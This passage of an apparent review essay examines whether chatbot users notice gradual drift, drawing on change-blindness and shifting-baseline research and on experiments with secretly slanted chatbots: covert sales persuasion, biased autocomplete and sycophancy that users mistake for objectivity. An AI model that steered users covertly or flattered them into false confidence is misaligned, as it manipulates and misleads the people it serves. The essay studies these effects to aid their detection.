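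In the first experiment, with 197 people, the chosen colours lagged behind the real ones by an average of 14 degrees on the colour wheel, and the error grew as the couch changed further. This is evidence against a simple delay, which would produce a constant error. In a second experiment, the couch stayed on screen while people answered, so they did not have to rely on memory. The average error was still 18 degrees, and 78% of the 198 participants said they had noticed no change.

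The third experiment tested whether the bias was specific to the couch or applied to colour in general. The couch changed into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. Serial dependence weakens when an object's identity changes, and the average error fell to about 6 degrees. Frey and Whitney take this as evidence that serial dependence causes the bias and contributes to slow change blindness.

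They have strong evidence for the bias but weaker evidence for its cause. In the second experiment, the colour chosen by people who had missed the change hardly depended on how far the couch's colour had shifted, as if they were still reporting the starting colour. The sudden appearance of a boat may also prompt people to look again more carefully, which would reduce the error whatever its cause. The share of people who reported noticing a change rose from 22% to 53% in the boat experiment, but Frey and Whitney acknowledge that some of them may have meant the change from couch to boat.

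These explanations are compatible, and each may apply to different changes. Overwriting best explains the results with rotating scenes, and vague memory those with changes between similar colours. The couch experiments also show that people can misjudge a colour that is still in front of them.

### What helps people notice

General warnings give limited help. In the dot experiment, a second group of 15 students also saw the pattern turn, but the researchers had told them it would differ each time. All 15 reported a change, compared with 4 of the 15 students who expected none. But the warned students could have said this without seeing a change, and the researchers did not test the warning with an unchanged pattern, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Only two warned students recognised that the pattern had rotated, compared with one in the unwarned group.

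Viewers of the colour videos also knew that something might change, but 88% missed the slow change. In the second memory experiment, the researchers asked 417 people about the coloured area before asking whether they had noticed any changes during the video. Even with that hint, at most 14 mentioned the slow change.

It helps more to know what to watch and where. Simons and colleagues note that people could see the gradual changes in their films if they attended to the right part of the picture. One reason is that vision is much sharper at the centre of gaze. *Demystifying visual awareness* (Rosenholtz, 2020) reports that people had to direct their gaze closer to hard-to-find changes to see them, even when they knew what would change and where. But looking in the right place is not enough. In one version of the colour videos, a mark drew viewers' eyes to the centre of the picture, on or near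 the coloured area, at the start and end of each video. Fifty people watched five videos each, and they reported only one slow change in 250 viewings.

The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. According to Frey and colleagues, viewers in the facial-expression study noticed more changes in later trials. In Frey and colleagues' own repeated trials, the four people who noticed one slow colour change never noticed another. But the team had chosen videos in which nobody had noticed the change before, which left little room for practice to help. Being busy with something else makes changes harder to notice. Gunnell and colleagues cite a study in which people found fewer changes while holding a natural conversation.

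People noticed gradual changes most reliably when they compared the beginning directly with the end. Every student in the dot experiment saw the 30-degree difference when the first and last patterns appeared in succession. One participant in a pilot study by Simons and colleagues made a similar comparison unaided. After the colour changes in several films failed to catch her attention, she began to memorise the opening picture, close her eyes and open them only at the end.

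### From pictures to chatbots

Some of the limitations that produce slow change blindness in pictures do not affect chatbot users. Vision is blurred at the edge of gaze, but people look directly at each line of text as they read. Serial dependence in the couch experiments drew on roughly the previous 20 seconds, so it cannot make answers given a month apart look alike. People may still judge new advice by the advice they are used to, but that would be a different process, working over months rather than seconds, and these experiments are not evidence for it.

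The memory problem is likely to be worse with a chatbot. A person who returns after a day has lost the brief, precise memory that the grey cover preserved and has only a lasting impression. In the laboratory, viewers' lasting impressions were too vague to distinguish related colours after a few seconds. The owner may remember that the assistant was "fairly cautious" in January, which could describe both an answer with three objections and an answer with one. Text may be easier to remember than a shade of colour, especially if a sentence hurt her or changed her plans, but to notice the change she would have to remember the average level of caution across dozens of answers.

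The pictures also varied much less than a chatbot's answers do. An unchanged picture is identical from one moment to the next, so false alarms were rare. None of the 15 students who saw the same dots throughout reported a change, and none of the 308 people who viewed the unchanged colour described a slow colour change. An unchanged chatbot's answers still vary, so its users could miss more changes and raise more false alarms than the laboratory participants did.

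Most of the changes that researchers have dated in deployed chatbots were abrupt. Viewers in the experiments easily caught a quick change of colour, but they were watching when it happened. A provider that updates a chatbot overnight makes the change while the user is away, so the hours between sessions hide the moment of change, as the door did. Classic change blindness is therefore the closer comparison for abrupt changes. In the photographs, even a quarter-second blank reduced detection of colour changes from 92% to 41%.

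The user has a large advantage over people in the picture experiments because she can often reread old conversations. They missed changes partly because the earlier state was gone, and those who saw it again usually recognised the difference at once. She can compare January's conversation with July's without relying on memory, but she still needs a reason to look, and the two plans may differ. She would get closer to the dot experiment's final comparison by sending January's question again several times, word for word, in new chats with the chatbot's memory turned off.

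The detection rates do not apply to chatbot users. The 12% who noticed the colour change were paid strangers looking at a cartoon for 20 seconds, with nothing at stake. A daily user has months of experience with the chatbot and may care a great deal about its advice, but she is usually trying to get something done rather than looking for changes. The experiments show that people can miss a large, central change in full view, even when they are looking for one. None of them changed the content of what people read, so they cannot show how often people miss a change in what a text recommends.

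## Shifting baselines and tolerance of gradual decline

The experiments with slowly changing pictures, dot patterns and voices lasted no more than an hour. Over months of daily use, people can also revise their idea of what is normal. The café owner may clearly remember the chatbot's objections in January and still find its approval in July unremarkable, because by then she expects approval.

### Fish, birds and weather

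Daniel Pauly's 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* described this problem among fisheries scientists. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the natural state and measured losses from there. Because stocks were already smaller when the next generation started, each saw only a moderate decline and nobody measured the total. Pauly thought old anecdotes could help. For instance, a colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna tangling his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

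*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth et al., 2009) distinguishes two kinds of amnesia. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people forget their own experience and believe that things have always been as they are now. Only personal amnesia applies to the café owner, who has used her assistant since January. Generational amnesia would affect someone who opens an account in July and assumes that chatbots have always been so agreeable.

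Recollections alone are not enough to identify either kind. A villager who remembers more sparrows may have a good memory or may be nostalgic. Papworth and colleagues therefore compared what residents of a Yorkshire village recalled about local birds with data on the bird populations. One of the researchers warns in Imperial College London's press release on the study, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, that time can warp memories and that "nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring" as a source of baselines.

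Shifting baseline syndrome became a popular idea well before there was much evidence for it. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones et al., 2020) still found little empirical support in the literature. It added some evidence from online questionnaires about ten British bird species, but it defines the syndrome as a change from one generation to the next, so it doesn't show whether a person would notice gradual change in a chatbot they use every day.

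Research on weather comes closer to that case. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore et al., 2019) combined American temperature records with more than two billion social media posts. Unusual temperatures prompted people to comment on the weather, but the comments became rarer when similar temperatures returned in later years. The paper estimates that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier. If so, the weather could keep seeming close to normal even during a large warming, provided the warming takes several decades.

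People seem to get used to an unusual first week of February within two to eight years, which is only a handful of encounters because that week comes once a year. A chatbot user can have that many encounters in a day, but nobody knows whether expectations about chatbots adjust after a similar number.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts and found that unusual temperatures continued to make them more negative even after people stopped remarking on the weather. A company that takes a fall in complaints for contentment could therefore be making a serious mistake, since users may stop mentioning a change that still affects them. However, the analysis covers whole counties, so it does not show what happened in any one person's memory.

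### A model of a moving expectation

Some simple arithmetic shows how an adjusting expectation can hide a large change. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any data. Let x be the assistant's behaviour on a given day, on a scale where higher numbers mean more readiness to approve, and let r be the behaviour that the café owner expects. After each day's conversation, she moves her expectation a fraction α of the way towards what she has just seen:

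new r = r + α(x − r)

The gap she feels is x − r, the difference between the day's behaviour and her expectation before she adjusts it. If the assistant drifts by s points a day, each day adds s to the gap and her adjustment removes a fraction α of it. The gap stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

felt gap = s/α

With s = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the gap reaches 0.65 after ten days and 0.96 after thirty, and settles at 1. After 300 days the assistant has moved 30 points, but the owner has never felt a gap larger than 1. If a single update had moved the assistant 30 points, she would have felt a gap of 30 the next morning.

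But she would not feel them for long. Each conversation removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after 33 days the jump also feels smaller than 1 point. In this model, a user who does not react to a sudden change within the first few weeks is unlikely to react later.

The result depends heavily on how fast she adjusts:

| Fraction adjusted each day (α) | Felt gap after 300 days of drift | Felt gap 30 days after a jump of 30 |
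|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed baseline) | 30 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 22.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 (compares only with the day before) | 0.1 | 0 |

Frequent use can make drift harder to notice. If the owner talks to the assistant only once a week and adjusts by a tenth of the gap at each conversation, the assistant drifts 0.7 points between conversations and the felt gap settles at 7. A daily user knows the chatbot better but feels a seventh of that gap. A real weekly user would also forget more between conversations, which the model doesn't include.

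Chance variation makes a small gap even harder to detect. If the assistant's answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 points, a felt gap of 1 point has a d′ (detectability index) of only about 0.2. Comparing a saved answer from the first day with one from day 300 gives a d′ of about 4.2.

The model probably overestimates how much change people tolerate, because it leaves out fixed standards. For example, the owner may have a rule against borrowing to pay rent. If the assistant drifted towards recommending such a loan, its advice would eventually break her rule, and she might object then, however gradual the drift had been. The model fits better when changes break no fixed rule, such as when the assistant drops one caveat after another.

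The comparison with fisheries may also be too optimistic, because an assistant, unlike a fish stock, gives advice that may change the standards people judge it by. For example, an assistant that keeps praising expansion plans may change how risky the owner thinks expansion is. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) proposes that repeated use can gradually shift people's beliefs, their thresholds for feeling confident and the way they interpret events, without their realising it. This proposal is theoretical, but if it is right, even a user who reread January's answers might judge them by standards she had partly acquired from the assistant, and so find their caution timid.

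### Rising standards for chatbots that stayed the same

Users' expectations can also change while the chatbot stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors to the site write a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models, and then vote for one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study used pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so an update was unlikely to explain a change in the votes.

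The verdicts became harsher. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the overall average was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least fifty votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Someone with only these figures could mistake the rise for a decline in model quality equivalent to a d′ of 0.29.

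The trend toward harsher votes was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts, so harder questions did not explain it. It also appeared in models whose answers kept a stable length, which counts against the possibility that companies had changed how they ran supposedly fixed models. Changes to the website did not explain the trend either. People who voted over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the trend was not explained by stricter visitors arriving. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

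Chen, Zheng and Zhu think that people's standards rose as chatbots in general improved. By their estimate, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of all votes in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023. The data cannot establish that better models caused the stricter verdicts, because model quality rose almost steadily over time, and other influences may have too. People may also have learned to spot more flaws without raising their standards.

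Direct comparisons were much more stable. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the share won by the stronger model showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). People need a standard in mind to say that both answers are bad, and that standard can shift, but they can choose the better of two answers on the screen without one. This is another reason for the café owner to reread January's answer beside July's.

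The votes also offer a rough check on how quickly expectations adjust. A strong model in one vote did not make visitors harsher in the next, as it should have if their expectations had moved noticeably towards each answer they saw. Across months, the rejection rate rose by 7.32 points for every 100-point rise in the models' average rating. If better models caused all of that increase and α were 0.1 per vote, a model rated 100 points higher in one vote should have raised the rejection rate in the next by about 0.7 points. The estimated change was −0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.09. Expectations about chatbots seem to draw on a long run of experience, much of it probably gained elsewhere. A heavy user could still adjust quickly from day to day, since ten answers with an α of 0.01 each add up to almost 0.1.

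When users' standards rise, a company that relies on their reports gets false alarms. Seventeen of the eighteen most frequently judged models appeared to get significantly worse, although none had been updated. Measuring the trend on other unchanged models and subtracting it removed most of this apparent decline, reducing the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company can do the same only if it keeps old models available for people to judge. The votes were about whether answers were good enough overall, so they don't show whether people's standards for honesty or bluntness rise in the same way.

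### When examples become rare

People can accurately expect how often something will happen while their idea of what counts as that thing changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Similarly, when clear examples of threatening faces and unethical requests became rare, people counted neutral faces as threatening and harmless requests as unethical. Neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it.

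This could hide a decline in criticism. Suppose that in January the owner counts an answer as critical only if it advises against her plan, and 30 answers in 100 do. By July only 10 in 100 advise against it, but another 20 contain a mild caveat. If she now counts caveats as criticism, she will still find 30 critical answers in 100 and conclude that the assistant is as critical as before. The effect could also cause false alarms. If a company made its chatbot less sycophantic, users might start to see flattery in ordinary politeness and report that nothing had improved.

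Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who search for rare targets, such as tumours on medical scans, usually become more reluctant to report one. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes both effects as reliable and says that which one occurs can depend on whether people are told after each judgement if they were right. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who missed rare fake identity cards, feedback did not solve the problem, and the paper does not recommend it as a remedy.

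A chatbot user seldom finds out whether an answer was flattery, so the effect that Levari and colleagues found seems the more likely one, though it may be weak. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers who judged pictures of skin lesions without feedback widened the target category only slightly when such lesions were rare, and the shift was not statistically significant. None of these experiments tested judgments of chatbot answers, so the size of the effect on a count like the owner's is unknown.

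### Separate events and smooth curves

If slow changes don't stand out, it may help to record them in a form that looks less smooth. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with charts in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that the idea came partly from a lake in Princeton, New Jersey. The town had seen no dramatic floods or wildfires, but the lake had not frozen for several winters in a row, and residents missed skating on it.

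In the first experiment, people saw a chart showing either a fictional town's winter temperatures or only whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the data so that both charts had equally strong trends. People who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more, and estimated a larger rise in temperature, than people who saw the temperature chart. Results were similar with real data from lakes.

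Across the experiments, which had 799 participants, the lake group's ratings of perceived impact averaged 0.40 standard deviations higher than the temperature group's (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is moderate, and the two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal.

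Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. Those who saw the yes-or-no record were more likely to report a turning point, and they agreed more closely on the year. The trend was gradual, so Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an illusion. The illusion is useful when the trend is real, but a format that makes people see a jump in a smooth trend might also make them see one in chance variation. The experiments measured how large people thought the impact was, not how well they could tell a changing climate from a stable one.

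Both charts also showed the whole history, so participants did not have to remember earlier winters. The difference came from how they read a record that someone else had kept. The café owner has no such record unless she makes one, for example by noting after each conversation whether the assistant advised her to wait.

Outside the laboratory, distinct events also seem to slightly affect how people remember the weather. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* compared local temperature records with answers from 1,605 people who rated the weather of 2022 against earlier years. After allowing for other weather conditions, each record-breaking day raised their rating of excessive daytime heat by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale. Forecasters also compare temperatures with a fixed baseline and tell the public when a record is broken, but chatbot users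 get no such report when their chatbot becomes more agreeable than it has ever been.

### Objecting to gradual misconduct

A person can notice a decline and still let it pass. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked whether people object less to wrongdoing that develops gradually. For example, they expected an accountant who had approved a client's honest accounts for three years to refuse illegal ones more readily than an accountant whose client had stretched the rules a little further each year.

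In their first experiment, they turned this into a game with 76 people. Each participant saw pictures of a jar of pennies with someone's estimate of the money in it, and could approve the estimate only by signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection, but they faced a one-in-ten chance of an inspection, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off.

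Gino and Bazerman reported that people were less likely to reject inflated estimates when the estimates had risen gradually. They attributed this partly to a failure to notice the change, by analogy with experiments on visual change. The design allows other explanations. Signing for $14 earned a participant 56 cents and risked an average penalty of 50 cents, so even someone who noticed the inflation had a small financial reason to approve it. Rejecting $14 after just signing for $13.60 would also have meant admitting, at least privately, that the previous signature was wrong.

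Whether the result is real matters more than these questions. According to Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a web page on the origin of the paper's data, Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. Max Bazerman, her only co-author, never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. He later took part in a direct replication of one representative experiment, which did not confirm the original finding. In February 2025 he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. His involvement means the replication was not fully independent, but he had more reason than most to hope it would succeed.

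Other studies by Gino have also failed to replicate. FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, lists a 2012 paper on honesty pledges by Gino, Bazerman and three others as retracted and records a failed replication from 2020. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failure to replicate an experiment on how chance outcomes affect moral judgements. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025) quotes a researcher named Ziani, who describes failing to replicate a study from a 2014 paper and finding serious anomalies in the original data. These problems do not prove that anything was wrong with the 2009 data. But the penny-jar experiments have a failed replication and a co-author has disowned the claims, so they cannot support a conclusion about how people respond to gradual decline.

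Gradual misconduct may not always be easier to accept than sudden misconduct. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments on people's own behaviour, in which participants were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when they could do so at once than when they had first committed minor ones. The payoffs were the same in both cases, and differences in how people evaluated the acts did not explain the result. These experiments count only against the general idea that small steps make wrongdoing easier, because bribing an official is different from watching a chatbot change.

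A study of auditors is closer to the monitor's task. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) first asked financial executives whether they would misreport a company's earnings. In some versions of the scenario, the executives had already faced a decision about a minor breach of the rules. They were willing to misreport when the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, whether or not the minor breach came first. When auditors assessed executives' decisions under the same conditions, the earlier breach made no difference to their assessments. However, the scenario included only one minor breach, and a longer series of small steps might have affected the auditors differently.

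The auditors did rate the risk of fraud higher when the chief financial officer's manner was negative, although executives had been willing to misreport when it was kind. The kind manner seems to have reassured the auditors, even though their job was to be suspicious. A chatbot's unchanged courtesy could reassure its users in the same way.

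## Single-session experiments on detecting a chatbot's slant

The auditors knew they were looking for fraud, but most people open a chatbot for other reasons, such as to get advice or find a book to read. Several experiments have measured how much bias people notice while using a chatbot for such purposes. Typically, researchers secretly make a chatbot favour one side, let each participant use it once, and then ask whether it seemed biased. The slant is at full strength from the start, so participants never see the chatbot change.

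The results still matter for drift because if most people miss a large, constant slant, they will probably also miss a small one that grows. But a first-time participant has no history with the chatbot, whereas the café owner has six months of it. She might notice that her assistant's answers have become softer when a stranger who first used it in July would find nothing odd. Direct comparisons on Chatbot Arena are consistent, which suggests that her advantage could be considerable, but only if she compares old answers with new ones.

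### A chatbot that sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers' software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

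One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the mildest version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second version had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants about the promotion and labeled those books "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

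Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
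| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chatbot persuades covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Salvi and colleagues emphasise lower detection figures: 17.9% for persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% for covert persuasion. These figures combine noticing a bias with naming the right books, because anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The share who reported bias measures more directly whether users notice.

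No group used a system without any promotion, so the experiment has no true false-alarm rate. The chatbot that only changed the order of the books comes closest, and 10.7% of its users reported bias. If all of those reports count as false alarms, d′ is 0.48 for the persuading chatbot, 0.99 with the warning and labels, and 0.19 for covert persuasion. These values may be slightly too low, because some of those users may have noticed the changed order. At a d′ of 0.48, someone who tried both chatbots would pick out the persuading one only about 63% of the time.

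The low figure for the persuading chatbot is surprising because its slant was easy to see. Each set of five recommendations contained one sponsored book, and the chatbot used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. It also wrote 67 more words about them on average. Participants had no history with the chatbot, but they could compare the sponsored book with the other four in every answer, and more than three-quarters still didn't report the slant.

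Shoppers may have missed the slant because they were paying attention to the sponsored books and not to the others. Salvi and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this does not prove that these tactics caused the choices. But it would help explain the low detection rate, since a shopper who reads an enthusiastic recommendation has little reason to ask why another book got one dull sentence. The café owner has the same difficulty noticing that her assistant no longer asks a question.

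Covert persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 13.8 percentage points compared with changing the order alone. It raised reports of bias by only 4.0 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so a company that only counted complaints would have seen almost no sign of the steering. The content of the complaints was more informative. In the covert persuasion group, 68% of the books that participants named in their complaints were sponsored, compared with 38% when the chatbot only changed the order. A company could therefore learn more by asking users which answer bothered them than by asking whether something seems wrong.

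Oddly, about 60% of the people who had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels next to books reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Participants may also have thought that openly labeled advertising isn't bias. If so, the question partly measured what people find objectionable, and some participants in the other groups may have noticed the sales talk but not minded it.

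Some participants minded the persuasion once they knew about it. Participants could give up their chosen book for a dollar, and in the group with undisclosed persuasion, 152 of 404 kept the book. After the researchers revealed the promotion, 26 of those 152 switched to the dollar, but most still wanted the book. Five people switched from the dollar to the book. However, the stakes were low because the e-book was free, and the researchers had asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which a careful buyer might have done.

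### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Research on opinions began with much weaker models. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the others had an assistant that used GPT-3 to suggest how their text might continue. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for or against social media. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

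People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. On the full answer scale, the two assistants moved opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. These effects are small, but participants had written only about five sentences.

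Jakesch and colleagues then asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those who held the opposing view. Even in the opposing group, more than half agreed that the suggestions were balanced.

Nobody used an even-handed assistant, so the experiment did not measure false alarms, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If 10% of people would also call an even-handed assistant unbalanced, participants who shared the assistant's view could not detect its slant (d′ = 0), and d′ for those who disagreed with it was 0.76. If only 2% would, the values rise to 0.77 and 1.53. The question also asked about balance and reasonableness together, and someone could find one-sided suggestions reasonable.

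An even-handed assistant would be difficult to build. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how an opinionated assistant changes the way people write, points out that every assistant must choose which arguments and examples to offer, and that models that seem neutral have political and moral biases. A researcher could at least make the assistant alternate between the two sides and then ask people the same question about balance.

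A larger study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), covered more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Its two experiments involved 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not realise that its suggestions were biased.

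Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted opinions by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers say people change their minds because they have, in effect, written the biased view themselves. This can't be the whole explanation if people who rejected the suggestions also changed their opinions. They may have been influenced by considering an argument while forming their own.

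The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but neither warning prevented the shift. Similarly, in the book experiment, the warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar finding by Fisher and colleagues, whose politically biased chatbots shifted people's opinions and budget decisions. Recognising the bias did little to protect participants from its influence.

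These failures are less discouraging for monitoring than they sound, because a user can notice and report a slant even while it influences her. In the book experiment, the warning and labels raised reports of bias by 17.6 points but hardly changed what people chose. A warning may therefore make users better at monitoring without protecting them from the slant. It would be less useful against drift, because whoever writes the warning must already know about the slant.

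### Flattery that passes for fairness

Sycophancy is a slant towards each user's own position, unlike a political slant, which favours the same side for everybody. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their behaviour either as justified and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

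After eight rounds of live conversation, people with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated their chatbot's answers about 9% better, trusted its competence and integrity 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

Many participants also called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, such descriptions were about equally common for the agreeable and the disapproving chatbot. Fortune (2026) interpreted similar ratings as a sign that users possibly could not tell the two kinds of answer apart. But the disapproving chatbot was also slanted, since it had instructions to condemn the user's behaviour whatever the facts. The results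 therefore show that people could mistake either chatbot for an impartial adviser, but not how they would have rated an impartial one.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral adviser for comparison. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. The experiments therefore provide no false-alarm rate, and they don't show how much of the difference in trust came from liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism. They do suggest that mistaking an agreeable adviser for an objective one is harmful. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the agreeable reply had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

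People seem far more perceptive when a researcher names the thing to look for. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots designed to be either high or low in sycophancy. The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other kind about 95% of the time. A general readiness to call chatbots sycophantic cannot explain this difference, because it would raise both sets of ratings. The difference was 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement but only 0.46 for excitement, which suggests that people were responding to more than an enthusiastic tone.

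This result is the strongest evidence that users can detect a slant in their favour. However, the chatbots differed sharply, and people knew from the questions which quality to judge. Listeners in the voice experiment likewise did much better once they knew that the pitch might change. A daily user seldom gets such a cue, and the contrast is much weaker when a chatbot drifts gradually.

The two findings are also compatible, since a person can recognise that a chatbot is agreeing with her and still believe that it is right to do so. Dan Jurafsky, a senior member of Cheng's team, told Stanford Report, in remarks that Fortune quotes, that sycophancy makes users more self-centred and morally dogmatic without their being aware of it.

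*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a reason why a reasonable person might not notice a chatbot's slant. If the chatbot supplies only examples that fit her hypothesis and she treats them as a fair sample, each one should make her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth. The paper tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle in which players see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and must discover the rule behind them. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" can keep collecting examples that fit without learning that the rule might be broader, such as "any rising numbers".

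A language model with no special instructions hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The café owner could be misled in the same way if she judged her assistant by whether its answers made sense, because answers selected to fit her plan would always make sense.

In an experiment with 224 people, however, Sun and Wang (2025) varied whether a chatbot was friendly and whether it adapted its views to the user's. When the chatbot was already friendly, this sycophancy made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. The café owner might therefore trust her courteous assistant less as it grows more agreeable, although she might not know why.

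### Which way the slant runs

People's judgments of a chatbot's bias depend partly on whether it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants viewed a chatbot as unbiased when it validated their beliefs and as highly biased when it challenged them. Yet the validating chatbots presented the facts one-sidedly, which made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

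Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that some participants talked to a chatbot with no special instructions. This condition shows how people respond to an ordinary product, but it may not serve as the missing control group. The results of the number puzzle suggest that an ordinary chatbot may be sycophantic too, so calling it biased would not necessarily be a false alarm.

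The assistant that wrote about social media produced a milder form of the same asymmetry. Of the people who agreed with it, 10% noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. An opposing argument may stand out more because the reader can think of the replies it leaves out, which would be a real difference in d′. Or people may be quicker to call an opponent biased, even one that treats them fairly, in which case they would also raise more false alarms. Separating these explanations would require testing an even-handed chatbot on people from both sides.

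Cheng and colleagues did not find this asymmetry in their experiments on personal conflicts, where people called the disapproving chatbot objective about as often as the agreeable one. This is possibly because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Someone unsure whether she behaved badly can accept criticism as fair, while someone with a settled view on abortion or gun control has already decided which side is wrong. If so, the café owner would be more likely to see bias in criticism of a plan she had already decided on than of one she was still weighing.

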